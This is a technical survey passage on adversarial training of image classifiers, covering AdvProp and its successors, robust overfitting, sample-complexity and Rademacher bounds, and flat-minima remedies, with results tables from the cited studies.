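Limiting perturbations to the L-infinity ball matters less. When Xie and colleagues stopped clipping them to 4/255, EfficientNet-B7 reached 85.3% accuracy, about the same as before. Even without clipping, five steps of 1/255 can change each pixel value by at most 5/255.

AdvProp is consistent with the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues, which limits the clean accuracy of classifiers that resist attack. Xie and colleagues aimed for clean accuracy and did not test whether the finished network, with only its main normalisation layers, resists PGD attacks. The network may still use many fragile features.

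### Why larger networks gain more

AdvProp helped large networks more than small ones. With the default attack, B0 lost 0.2 points and B7 gained 0.7. With the weakest attack, a single step at 1/255, B0 had its best result, a gain of 0.3 points, and B7 gained 0.5. When Xie and colleagues raised the radius to 6/255, B7 reached 85.3%, slightly better than with the default attack. B8, an even larger network, improved from 84.8% to 85.5%.

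Overfitting does not seem to explain why larger networks gained more from attacked images. If larger networks gained more from any regulariser because they overfit more, then AutoAugment, a learned set of image transformations such as rotation and shearing, should also have helped B7 more than B0. Starting from basic pre-processing, AutoAugment added 0.5 points to both, while AdvProp added 0.3 to B0 and 0.9 to B7.

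Xie and colleagues suggest instead that a large network has enough capacity to represent clean and attacked images similarly. They tested this by classifying clean images with the auxiliary layers in place of the main ones. Accuracy dropped by 3.4 points in B0 but only 1.9 in B7, so the two sets of layers were closer to interchangeable in the larger network.

PGD training can fail completely when the network has too little capacity. Mądry and colleagues started from a tiny MNIST network, with two convolutional layers of two and four filters and a hidden layer of 64 units, and repeatedly doubled its size. Even the small versions learned to classify digits with ordinary training, but they gave the same class for every image when trained with PGD at a radius of 0.3.

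This collapse is a reasonable solution to the min-max problem. A network that gives all ten classes equal probability has a loss of about 2.30 on every image, and no attack can raise it. If a small network can separate the clean digits but not the L-infinity balls around them, its loss on attacked images may be well above 2.30, in which case ignoring the image gives a lower training loss.

### The amount of training data

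Tsipras and colleagues trained networks on subsets of different sizes and found that adversarial training could raise clean accuracy when examples were few. The advantage shrank as they added examples, and ordinary training was more accurate on the full datasets. They saw this under both L2 and L-infinity limits, although the benefit was more pronounced on MNIST than on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

Their explanation is that the ball supplies information the training set lacks. With few examples, a network may learn accidental patterns, and training it to ignore small changes removes some of these patterns. With many examples, the accidental patterns average out, and the attack mostly removes useful features. Lyu and colleagues' L2 results on CIFAR-10 show a slight trend in the same direction. The method lowered the error by 0.79 points with 40,000 training images and by 0.65 with 50,000.

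More data still helps an adversarially trained network in absolute terms. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) trained ViT-base, a standard vision transformer, with five-step PGD on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, and found that both clean and robust error fell as the number of training examples increased. This is compatible with the earlier result, because extra examples can improve ordinary training even more.

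### The cost of AdvProp and its successors

AdvProp takes about seven times as much computation as ordinary training. Mei, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Fast AdvProp*, count one pass for the clean image, five for the attack and one for training on the attacked image. They reproduced AdvProp on ResNet-50 and then cut the number of epochs to match the computation used in ordinary training.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Relative cost | Clean ImageNet accuracy (%) |
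|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 76.2 |
| AdvProp, five attack steps | 7 | 77.0 |
| AdvProp, five attack steps, fewer epochs | 1 | 66.8 |
| AdvProp, one attack step | 3 | 77.5 |
| AdvProp, one attack step, fewer epochs | 1 | 73.9 |
| Fast AdvProp | 1 | 76.5 |

With the same amount of computation, the original method did much worse than ordinary training. A fair test of the full-length runs would also train the ordinary network for three or seven times as many epochs, to see how much of the gain comes from the extra computation alone.

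Fast AdvProp attacks only 20% of the images, with a single step at 1/255, and reuses the attack's gradient computation to update the weights. It raised accuracy by 0.3 points on ResNet-50 and ResNet-152 but not at all on ResNet-101, so the clean-accuracy benefit almost disappears at equal training compute. Raising the share of attacked images to 50% lowered ResNet-50's accuracy to 75.4%. Mei and colleagues attribute this drop to the shorter training schedule, since each attacked image uses more of the available compute.

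Mei and colleagues' first version also had a form of label leaking. The network classified 88.0% of the attacked training images correctly but only 73.3% of the clean ones. Batch normalisation was passing information between images in the same batch. When they shuffled the attacked images between processors, the problem went away and validation accuracy rose from 74.5% to 75.1%.

Training on attacked images can also improve vision transformers. Pyramid adversarial training, a 2022 method that combines changes at several spatial scales, raises accuracy on both clean and unusual images, but it too can take seven times as much computation as ordinary training. *Universal Pyramid Adversarial Training for Improved ViT Performance* (Chiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) replaces the separate attack on each image with one pattern shared by the whole dataset. This reduces computation by up to 70% compared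 with the original method and keeps most of the benefit. If a single shared pattern is enough, improving clean accuracy may not require a careful search of the ball around each image.

### Corrupted and unusual images

AdvProp's gains are much larger on difficult images than on ordinary ones. Xie and colleagues used three test sets. ImageNet-C applies 15 kinds of corruption, each at five levels of severity. ImageNet-A contains 7,500 unaltered photographs chosen because networks find them hard. Stylized-ImageNet replaces the texture of each image but keeps its overall shapes. These are the results for EfficientNet-B7:

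| Training | Mean corruption error on ImageNet-C (lower is better) | Accuracy on ImageNet-A (%) | Accuracy on Stylized-ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 59.4 | 37.7 | 21.8 |
| Shared normalisation | 56.0 | 40.4 | 25.1 |
| AdvProp | 52.9 | 44.7 | 26.6 |

AdvProp improved EfficientNet-B7's scores by 6.5 points on ImageNet-C, 7.0 on ImageNet-A and 4.8 on Stylized-ImageNet, compared with 0.7 on ordinary ImageNet images. Normalising clean and adversarial images separately hardly affected B7's accuracy on clean images but accounted for about half of its improvement on ImageNet-C. Smaller networks gained less on the naturally difficult photographs in ImageNet-A. B0 improved by only 0.4 points there, compared with 4.5 on ImageNet-C.

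The benefit for corrupted images also remains when training compute is equal. Fast AdvProp lowered the corruption error by 2.1 points on ResNet-50, 3.0 on ResNet-101 and 2.5 on ResNet-152, although clean accuracy barely changed. When Mei and colleagues applied it to object detection, the score on clean images stayed at 35.8 and the score on corrupted images rose from 17.6 to 19.0.

Image frequencies may be part of the explanation. Low frequencies are broad, smooth variations in brightness, and high frequencies are fine detail. Xie and colleagues cite earlier findings that adversarially trained networks are much more robust to high-frequency noise, less sensitive to distorted texture and more reliant on shape. These traits would help with grainy images and with Stylized-ImageNet.

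The same preference could reduce accuracy in fog or poor light. If contrast falls to a tenth of its original level, an edge of 80/255 becomes one of 8/255, which a network trained at that radius may have learned to ignore. A mean over 15 kinds of corruption could hide this drop in accuracy, so results for each kind would be more informative.

A network that relies more on shape can also be less accurate on ordinary images. In the equal-compute comparison, ResNet-152 with full AdvProp scored 69.0% on clean images, compared with 78.3% for ordinary training, but it scored higher on Stylized-ImageNet (13.2% compared with 10.5%). Mei and colleagues suggest that the larger share of attacked images had biased the network towards shape.

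## Robustness on training images and on test images

Adversarial training searches for perturbations only within the L-infinity balls around its training images. An attacker starts from an image the network has never seen, so the low loss around training images has to carry over to new images to be useful in practice. On CIFAR-10, much of it does not carry over. Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, cite a PGD-trained residual network with about 96% accuracy on attacked training images and 47% on attacked test images.

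### Input gradients away from the training images

Weight decay shrinks the weights, and the network uses the same weights on training and test images. A penalty on the input gradient of the loss, however, is averaged over the training images, like the training loss, so it can be low on those images and high on others.

Suppose an image has one pixel, and the training set contains two images, one with value 0.2 and label 0 and the other with value 0.8 and label 1. If the classifier's output rises linearly from 0 to 1 between them, its slope is 1/0.6, or about 1.7. If training flattens the output within 0.1 of each training image, the output has to rise from 0 to 1 between 0.3 and 0.7, where the slope becomes 2.5. The gradient at a test image of 0.5 is now steeper than before, although the gradient at both training images is zero.

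Simon-Gabriel and colleagues saw the same divergence in their networks for enlarged CIFAR-10 images. As training went on, the average gradient norm fell on the training images and rose on the test images. The gap also grew with √d, where d is the number of pixel values. They suggest that, away from the training images, a network tends to recover the gradients it had before training, which grow with √d.

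Test error kept falling throughout training, but the cross-entropy on test images began to rise after about 40 epochs, and vulnerability to attack rose with it. Stopping earlier therefore gave a more robust network, though its clean accuracy was a few points lower.

### Robust overfitting

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) measured how robustness on test images changes over a full training run in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*. They trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 with ten-step PGD at 8/255, and divided the learning rate by ten at epochs 100 and 150. Shortly after the first reduction, robust error (the share of test images misclassified under attack) dropped to 43.2%. It then rose to 51.4% by the end of training while the adversarial loss on the training images kept falling, a pattern they named robust overfitting.

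Clean test error fell slightly over the same period, from 13.9% to 13.4%. Subtracting it from the robust error gives the share of images that the network gets wrong only under attack, which rose from 29.3% to 38.0%. The rise in robust error therefore came entirely from these images, the part of the error that the adversarial penalty is meant to control. Catastrophic overfitting is a different failure, which a stronger attack can reveal on the training images.

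Rice and colleagues found robust overfitting on every dataset they tried. Below, the L-infinity radius is 8/255 (4/255 for ImageNet) and the L2 radius is 128/255 (76/255 for ImageNet). SVHN is a dataset of photographed house numbers.

| Data | L-infinity: lowest robust error (%) | L-infinity: final (%) | L2: lowest robust error (%) | L2: final (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 39.0 | 45.6 | 25.2 | 26.4 |
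| CIFAR-10 | 43.2 | 51.4 | 28.4 | 31.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.9 | 78.6 | 56.8 | 62.5 |
| ImageNet | 62.7 | 85.5 | 63.0 | 94.8 |

On SVHN and CIFAR-10, the rise is much larger under the L-infinity norm than under the L2 norm. The L2 attacks are also weaker there, so either the norm or the strength of the attack could explain the difference. The ImageNet figures are rough, because they come from further training of networks that others had released, and the L-infinity network's robust error varied by about nine points between the last epochs. That network's clean error also rose, from 37.0% to 50.5%, so the damage on ImageNet was not limited to the penalty.

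Lowering the learning rate more gradually smoothed the curve on CIFAR-10, but the networks still overfitted and their best epoch was worse. Wider networks also overfitted. Increasing the width eventually lowered both the best and the final robust error, but a large gap between them remained at every width.

### What early stopping explains

The simplest remedy is to keep the weights from the best epoch. Rice and colleagues held back 1,000 training images to find that epoch without using the test set. With a ResNet-18, the epoch they chose this way had a robust error of 46.9%, compared with 46.7% for the epoch that was best on the test images.

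Early stopping also changed how newer methods compared with plain PGD training. The published robust error for TRADES was 43.4%, while PGD training on the same architecture, stopped at its best epoch, reached 42.3% under the same attack. When TRADES training continued to the end, its robust error rose to 50.6%, so much of its apparent advantage over earlier PGD results had come from early stopping.

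Rice and colleagues then trained ResNet-18 with the usual remedies for overfitting, choosing the best strength for each. These included cutout, which masks a square patch of each training image, and mixup, which trains on weighted averages of two images and their labels.

| Remedy | Lowest robust error (%) | Final robust error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping on held-out images | 46.7 | 46.9 |
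| L1 weight penalty | 48.6 | 53.0 |
| L2 weight penalty | 46.4 | 55.2 |
| Cutout | 46.7 | 48.8 |
| Mixup | 46.3 | 49.1 |
| 500,000 extra images with machine-made labels | 40.2 | 47.1 |

Stronger weight penalties suppressed the overfitting only by making the network fit badly in general. Of the remedies, only extra images clearly improved on early stopping, and they still had to be combined with it because robust error varied by several points between consecutive late epochs.

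### How a regulariser can overfit

Adversarial training can overfit even though it acts as a regulariser. Xing, Song and Cheng (2021), in *On the Generalization Properties of Adversarial Training*, show this for linear regression with far more features than examples. Under an L2 attack, the adversarial training loss goes to zero, but the adversarial loss on new data approaches that of a model that always predicts zero.

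A rough calculation shows why the penalty doesn't prevent this. If 100 examples have 10,000 independent features each, and the features and targets all have a typical size of 1, coefficients with an L2 norm of only about √(100/10,000) = 0.1 can fit every example exactly. An attack of radius 0.5 then shifts each prediction by at most 0.05, so the worst squared error on the training examples is only 0.0025. On a new example, the prediction has a typical size of 0.1 and the target has a typical size of 1, so the model does hardly better than predicting zero, even though it is insensitive to small changes, as the penalty requires.

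Xing and colleagues find that L-infinity training fails in a similar way when the attack is weak, and that adding a Lasso penalty fixes this if only a few features matter. The failure agrees with Ribeiro and colleagues' finding that L-infinity training still fits every example perfectly below a threshold radius. Deep networks are not linear, but one with millions of weights has a similar freedom to fit 50,000 training images almost individually.

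### How many more examples robustness needs

Having too few examples also hurts ordinary training, so the theory has to explain why robustness suffers more. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) study two classes whose examples are noisy copies of θ and −θ, where θ is an unknown vector of length √d. The noise is normal, with standard deviation σ in each coordinate.

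For example, let d be 3,072, let every coordinate of θ be 1 or −1, and let σ be 4. The noise in each coordinate is then four times the signal. But if we multiply a single training example by its label and use the result as the weights w of a linear classifier, it classifies more than 99% of new examples correctly. The signal adds up across the coordinates to an average margin of about 3,072, while the noise mostly cancels, leaving a standard deviation of about 900.

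An L-infinity attack of radius 0.5 lowers the margin by 0.5‖w‖₁, and the noise in the weights does not cancel in the L1 norm. The weights have an average absolute value of about 3.3, so the attack lowers the margin by about 5,050, and accuracy drops below 2%. Averaging 16 training examples instead of using one reduces the noise in each weight to 1. The attack then lowers the margin by about 1,790, and accuracy under attack is above 99%.

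In general, averaging n examples divides the noise in the weights by √n, so n has to grow in proportion to ε²σ². Schmidt and colleagues allow σ² to be as large as a constant times √d, which still leaves one example enough for clean accuracy. At that noise level, the number of examples needed for robustness lies between

c · ε²√d / log d and c′ · ε²√d,

where c and c′ are constants. The lower limit applies to every learning algorithm, linear or not. With too few examples, the best estimate of θ is smaller than ε in every coordinate. An attacker can subtract it from one class and add it to the other, after which the training data give no way to tell the two classes apart.

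Since √d is about 55 for CIFAR-10 and 388 for ImageNet, robustness could require many more examples, though the constants are unknown and photographs are not noisy copies of two vectors. The number also depends heavily on the kind of data. Schmidt and colleagues also study inputs whose coordinates are all 1 or −1. Linear classifiers again need many more examples for robustness, but a classifier that first rounds each coordinate to 1 or −1 undoes any attack with a radius below 1 and needs only one example. Networks learn similar thresholding filters on MNIST. Building such filters into the network greatly reduced the number of images needed for robustness on MNIST but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

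Schmidt and colleagues tested the main prediction on SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images. As they added images, clean accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did. They concluded that CIFAR-10, which has only 50,000 training images, may be too small to train a standard convolutional network robustly.

### The Rademacher bound

Yin and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without assuming a particular distribution. They use Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of functions can fit noise. Give each of the n training examples a random sign, sᵢ = 1 or −1. The complexity of the class is

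average over the signs of max over f of (1/n) Σᵢ sᵢ f(xᵢ).

With high probability, the gap between training and test loss is at most a multiple of this complexity plus a term that shrinks like 1/√n.

For a linear classifier under an L-infinity attack, f is the attacked margin, y(w·x) − ε‖w‖₁. The second part is the same for every example, so after multiplication by the random signs it contributes ε‖w‖₁ times the average sign, which has a typical size of 1/√n. If the classifier's weights satisfy ‖w‖_p ≤ W, their L1 norm can be as large as W · d^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The attack therefore adds at most

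ε · W · d^(1/q) / √n

to the complexity. Yin and colleagues also prove that the adversarial complexity is never below the ordinary one, and never below a fixed fraction of this extra term. The dependence on d is thus a property of the class and cannot be removed by a cleverer proof.

The dimension factor disappears only when p = 1, because q is then infinite and d^(1/q) = 1. These are the values for CIFAR-10, with W = 1, a radius of 8/255 and 50,000 examples.

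| Norm that limits the weights | Dimension factor | Extra term |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 1 | 0.00014 |
| L2 | 55 | 0.0078 |
| L-infinity | 3,072 | 0.43 |

The rows restrict the classifier to different degrees. A weight vector of L2 length one that uses all pixel values equally has an L1 norm of 55, so the L1 limit excludes it. A small L1 norm removes the dimension factor, but this helps only if an accurate classifier can have such weights. In a linear model, L-infinity adversarial training penalises the L1 norm, so it should also limit its own generalisation gap to some extent.

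For ReLU networks whose layers can stretch a vector only by a limited amount, Yin and colleagues prove that the adversarial complexity contains a term proportional to ε√(d/n). The corresponding bound for ordinary training depends on d only logarithmically. High complexity allows a large gap between training and test robustness but does not guarantee one, because it describes the whole class of networks rather than the one that training finds. *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* (2020) extends the linear analysis to attacks under any Lp norm and identifies exactly when the extra dimension-dependent term appears.

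Yin and colleagues suggest L1 penalties on the weights as a remedy, and such penalties reduced the adversarial generalisation error in their MNIST experiments. Rice and colleagues had less success with a ResNet-18, which still had a final robust error of 53.0% with an L1 penalty. However, they penalised the weights of every layer, and the L1 norm of all the weights in a deep network is a poor measure of how sensitive the network is to its input.

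### More images

Under both theories, more training examples should narrow the gap, and the extra images in Rice and colleagues' experiment did narrow it. An ordinary classifier labelled 500,000 photographs from a larger collection, and adversarial training then used those labels as if they were correct. Some labels must have been wrong, but each photograph added another ball in which training had to keep the loss low.

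A generative model can supply further images, as it did for Bartoldson and colleagues. Images from a generator trained only on CIFAR-10 contain no new information about the classes, but they can still help an adversarially trained network because training imposes the penalty at these new points too.

### Flatter minima

Other remedies aim to end training at a flat minimum, where small changes to the weights barely raise the adversarial loss. One argument for flatness treats the loss on test images as a slightly shifted copy of the loss on training images. If the shift moves the minimum by 0.1 along some direction in weight space, the test loss at the trained weights is ½ × curvature × 0.1² above its own minimum, which is 0.5 at a curvature of 100 and 0.05 at a curvature of 10.

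Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, found that flatness decreases markedly during robust overfitting, so early stopping in effect selects a flatter minimum. Variants of adversarial training that gave more robust networks also ended in flatter minima. This evidence is correlational, but weight scale alone cannot explain the correlation because rescaling the weights does not change their flatness measures.

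*Adversarial weight perturbation* tests the idea more directly by training for flatness. Let ρ(w) be the adversarial loss on the training images. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) adds a second term to it:

ρ(w) + [ρ(w + v) − ρ(w)],

where v is the change to the weights that raises the adversarial loss most. This is the same construction as the penalty G from the min-max objective, applied to weights instead of pixels. Training therefore attacks the images, then attacks the weights, and updates w to lower the loss at w + v. The size of v in each layer may be at most a fraction γ of the size of that layer's weights. With γ = 0.01, a layer whose weights have a norm of 20 can change by 0.2. A fixed limit would be easy to evade, because a layer followed by batch normalisation can double its weights without changing the network's output, which halves the effect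 of any fixed change.

Weight averaging is cheaper. After each training step, it updates a second copy of the weights,

w̄ ← τw̄ + (1 − τ)w,

and uses w̄ for testing. With τ = 0.999, the copy averages over roughly the last 1,000 steps. Along a steep direction, successive steps tend to jump from one side of the valley to the other, and averaging cancels most of this movement. It also dilutes whatever the network has learned from the most recent batches.

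*Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (2023) observes that many remedies for robust overfitting mainly find flatter minima. Its own method, which replaces hard training labels with softened ones, also finds flatter minima. As the weights moved in a random direction, the adversarial loss on CIFAR-10 test images rose more slowly with this method than with ordinary adversarial training.

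### Sharpness during adversarial training

Adversarial training can also lower the curvature in weight space without any such addition. Feng and Paudice tracked sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian of the loss with respect to the weights, and held the attacked images fixed while computing it.

Sharpness determines whether gradient descent is stable. On a quadratic loss with curvature s, each step with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηs. At η = 0.01, a curvature of 150 gives a factor of −0.5, so the weights jump across the minimum but get closer to it. A curvature of 250 gives a factor of −1.5, so they move further away. The weights converge only if s is below the limit 2/η, which is 200 here. In ordinary training with full-batch gradient descent, sharpness usually rises to this limit and then hovers around it, which is called the edge of stability.

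Under adversarial training, sharpness also rose at first, but then it oscillated with a downward trend and fell well below 2/η. Feng and Paudice saw this in a fully connected network, a convolutional network, a residual network and a vision transformer, with both FGSM and PGD. It also happened under L2 attacks, so it is not specific to the L-infinity ball. When Feng and Paudice made small random changes to the images instead of adversarial ones, sharpness behaved as in ordinary training, which suggests that changing the images at every step is not enough to cause the effect.

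Feng and Paudice explain the effect with a model that has two weights, a and b, and a loss that depends on the product ab. Without an attack, the loss is zero whenever a = 0, however large b is, and the sharpness there is b². Gradient descent can therefore stop at a point close to the stability limit of 2/η. An attack that shifts a by up to c makes the loss at a = 0 depend on cb, so training has to shrink b as well. They prove that b goes to zero and that the final sharpness is at most of order η + c², which is far below the stability limit when η and c are small.

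This seems to conflict with Stutz and colleagues' finding that minima get sharper as robust overfitting sets in, but the settings differ. Feng and Paudice used at most 1,000 CIFAR-10 images from four classes, a squared-error loss, radii of 2/255 to 4/255 and a constant learning rate. In Rice and colleagues' CIFAR-10 runs, overfitting began after a tenfold cut in the learning rate, which raises the stability limit tenfold and makes much sharper minima reachable. Measuring sharpness and robust test error together through such a cut would show whether it explains the apparent conflict.

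### Robust accuracy so far

A 2024 network by Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.7% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and Swin-L reached 62.3% on ImageNet at 4/255. Newer networks may have passed both figures.

Rice and colleagues changed one thing at a time in their experiments, which gives a rough idea of where such gains come from. All results below are for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and every row except the first compares networks at their best epoch.

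| Change | Robust error before (%) | Robust error after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Stop PGD training at its best epoch | 51.4 | 43.2 |
| Replace ResNet-18 with a wide residual network | 46.7 | 43.2 |
| Add 500,000 images to ResNet-18's training set | 46.7 | 40.2 |
| Replace PGD training with TRADES on the wide network | 43.2 | 45.0 |

More data and larger networks each lowered the error by several points, but changing the objective did not. The objective can matter more, since local linearity regularisation gained three points over adversarial training in a comparison by Qin and colleagues. But robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen by about 28 points since Mądry and colleagues reported 45.8% in 2017, even though the attack used to measure it is now stronger. Better choices of when to stop training, more data and larger networks probably account for most of that rise.

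The split is harder to estimate on ImageNet. The two Swin-B networks in Reznik and colleagues' list, from 2022 and 2024, differ by 19 points in robust accuracy. Network size cannot explain that gap, but the training data, the schedule and the objective could all have contributed to it.
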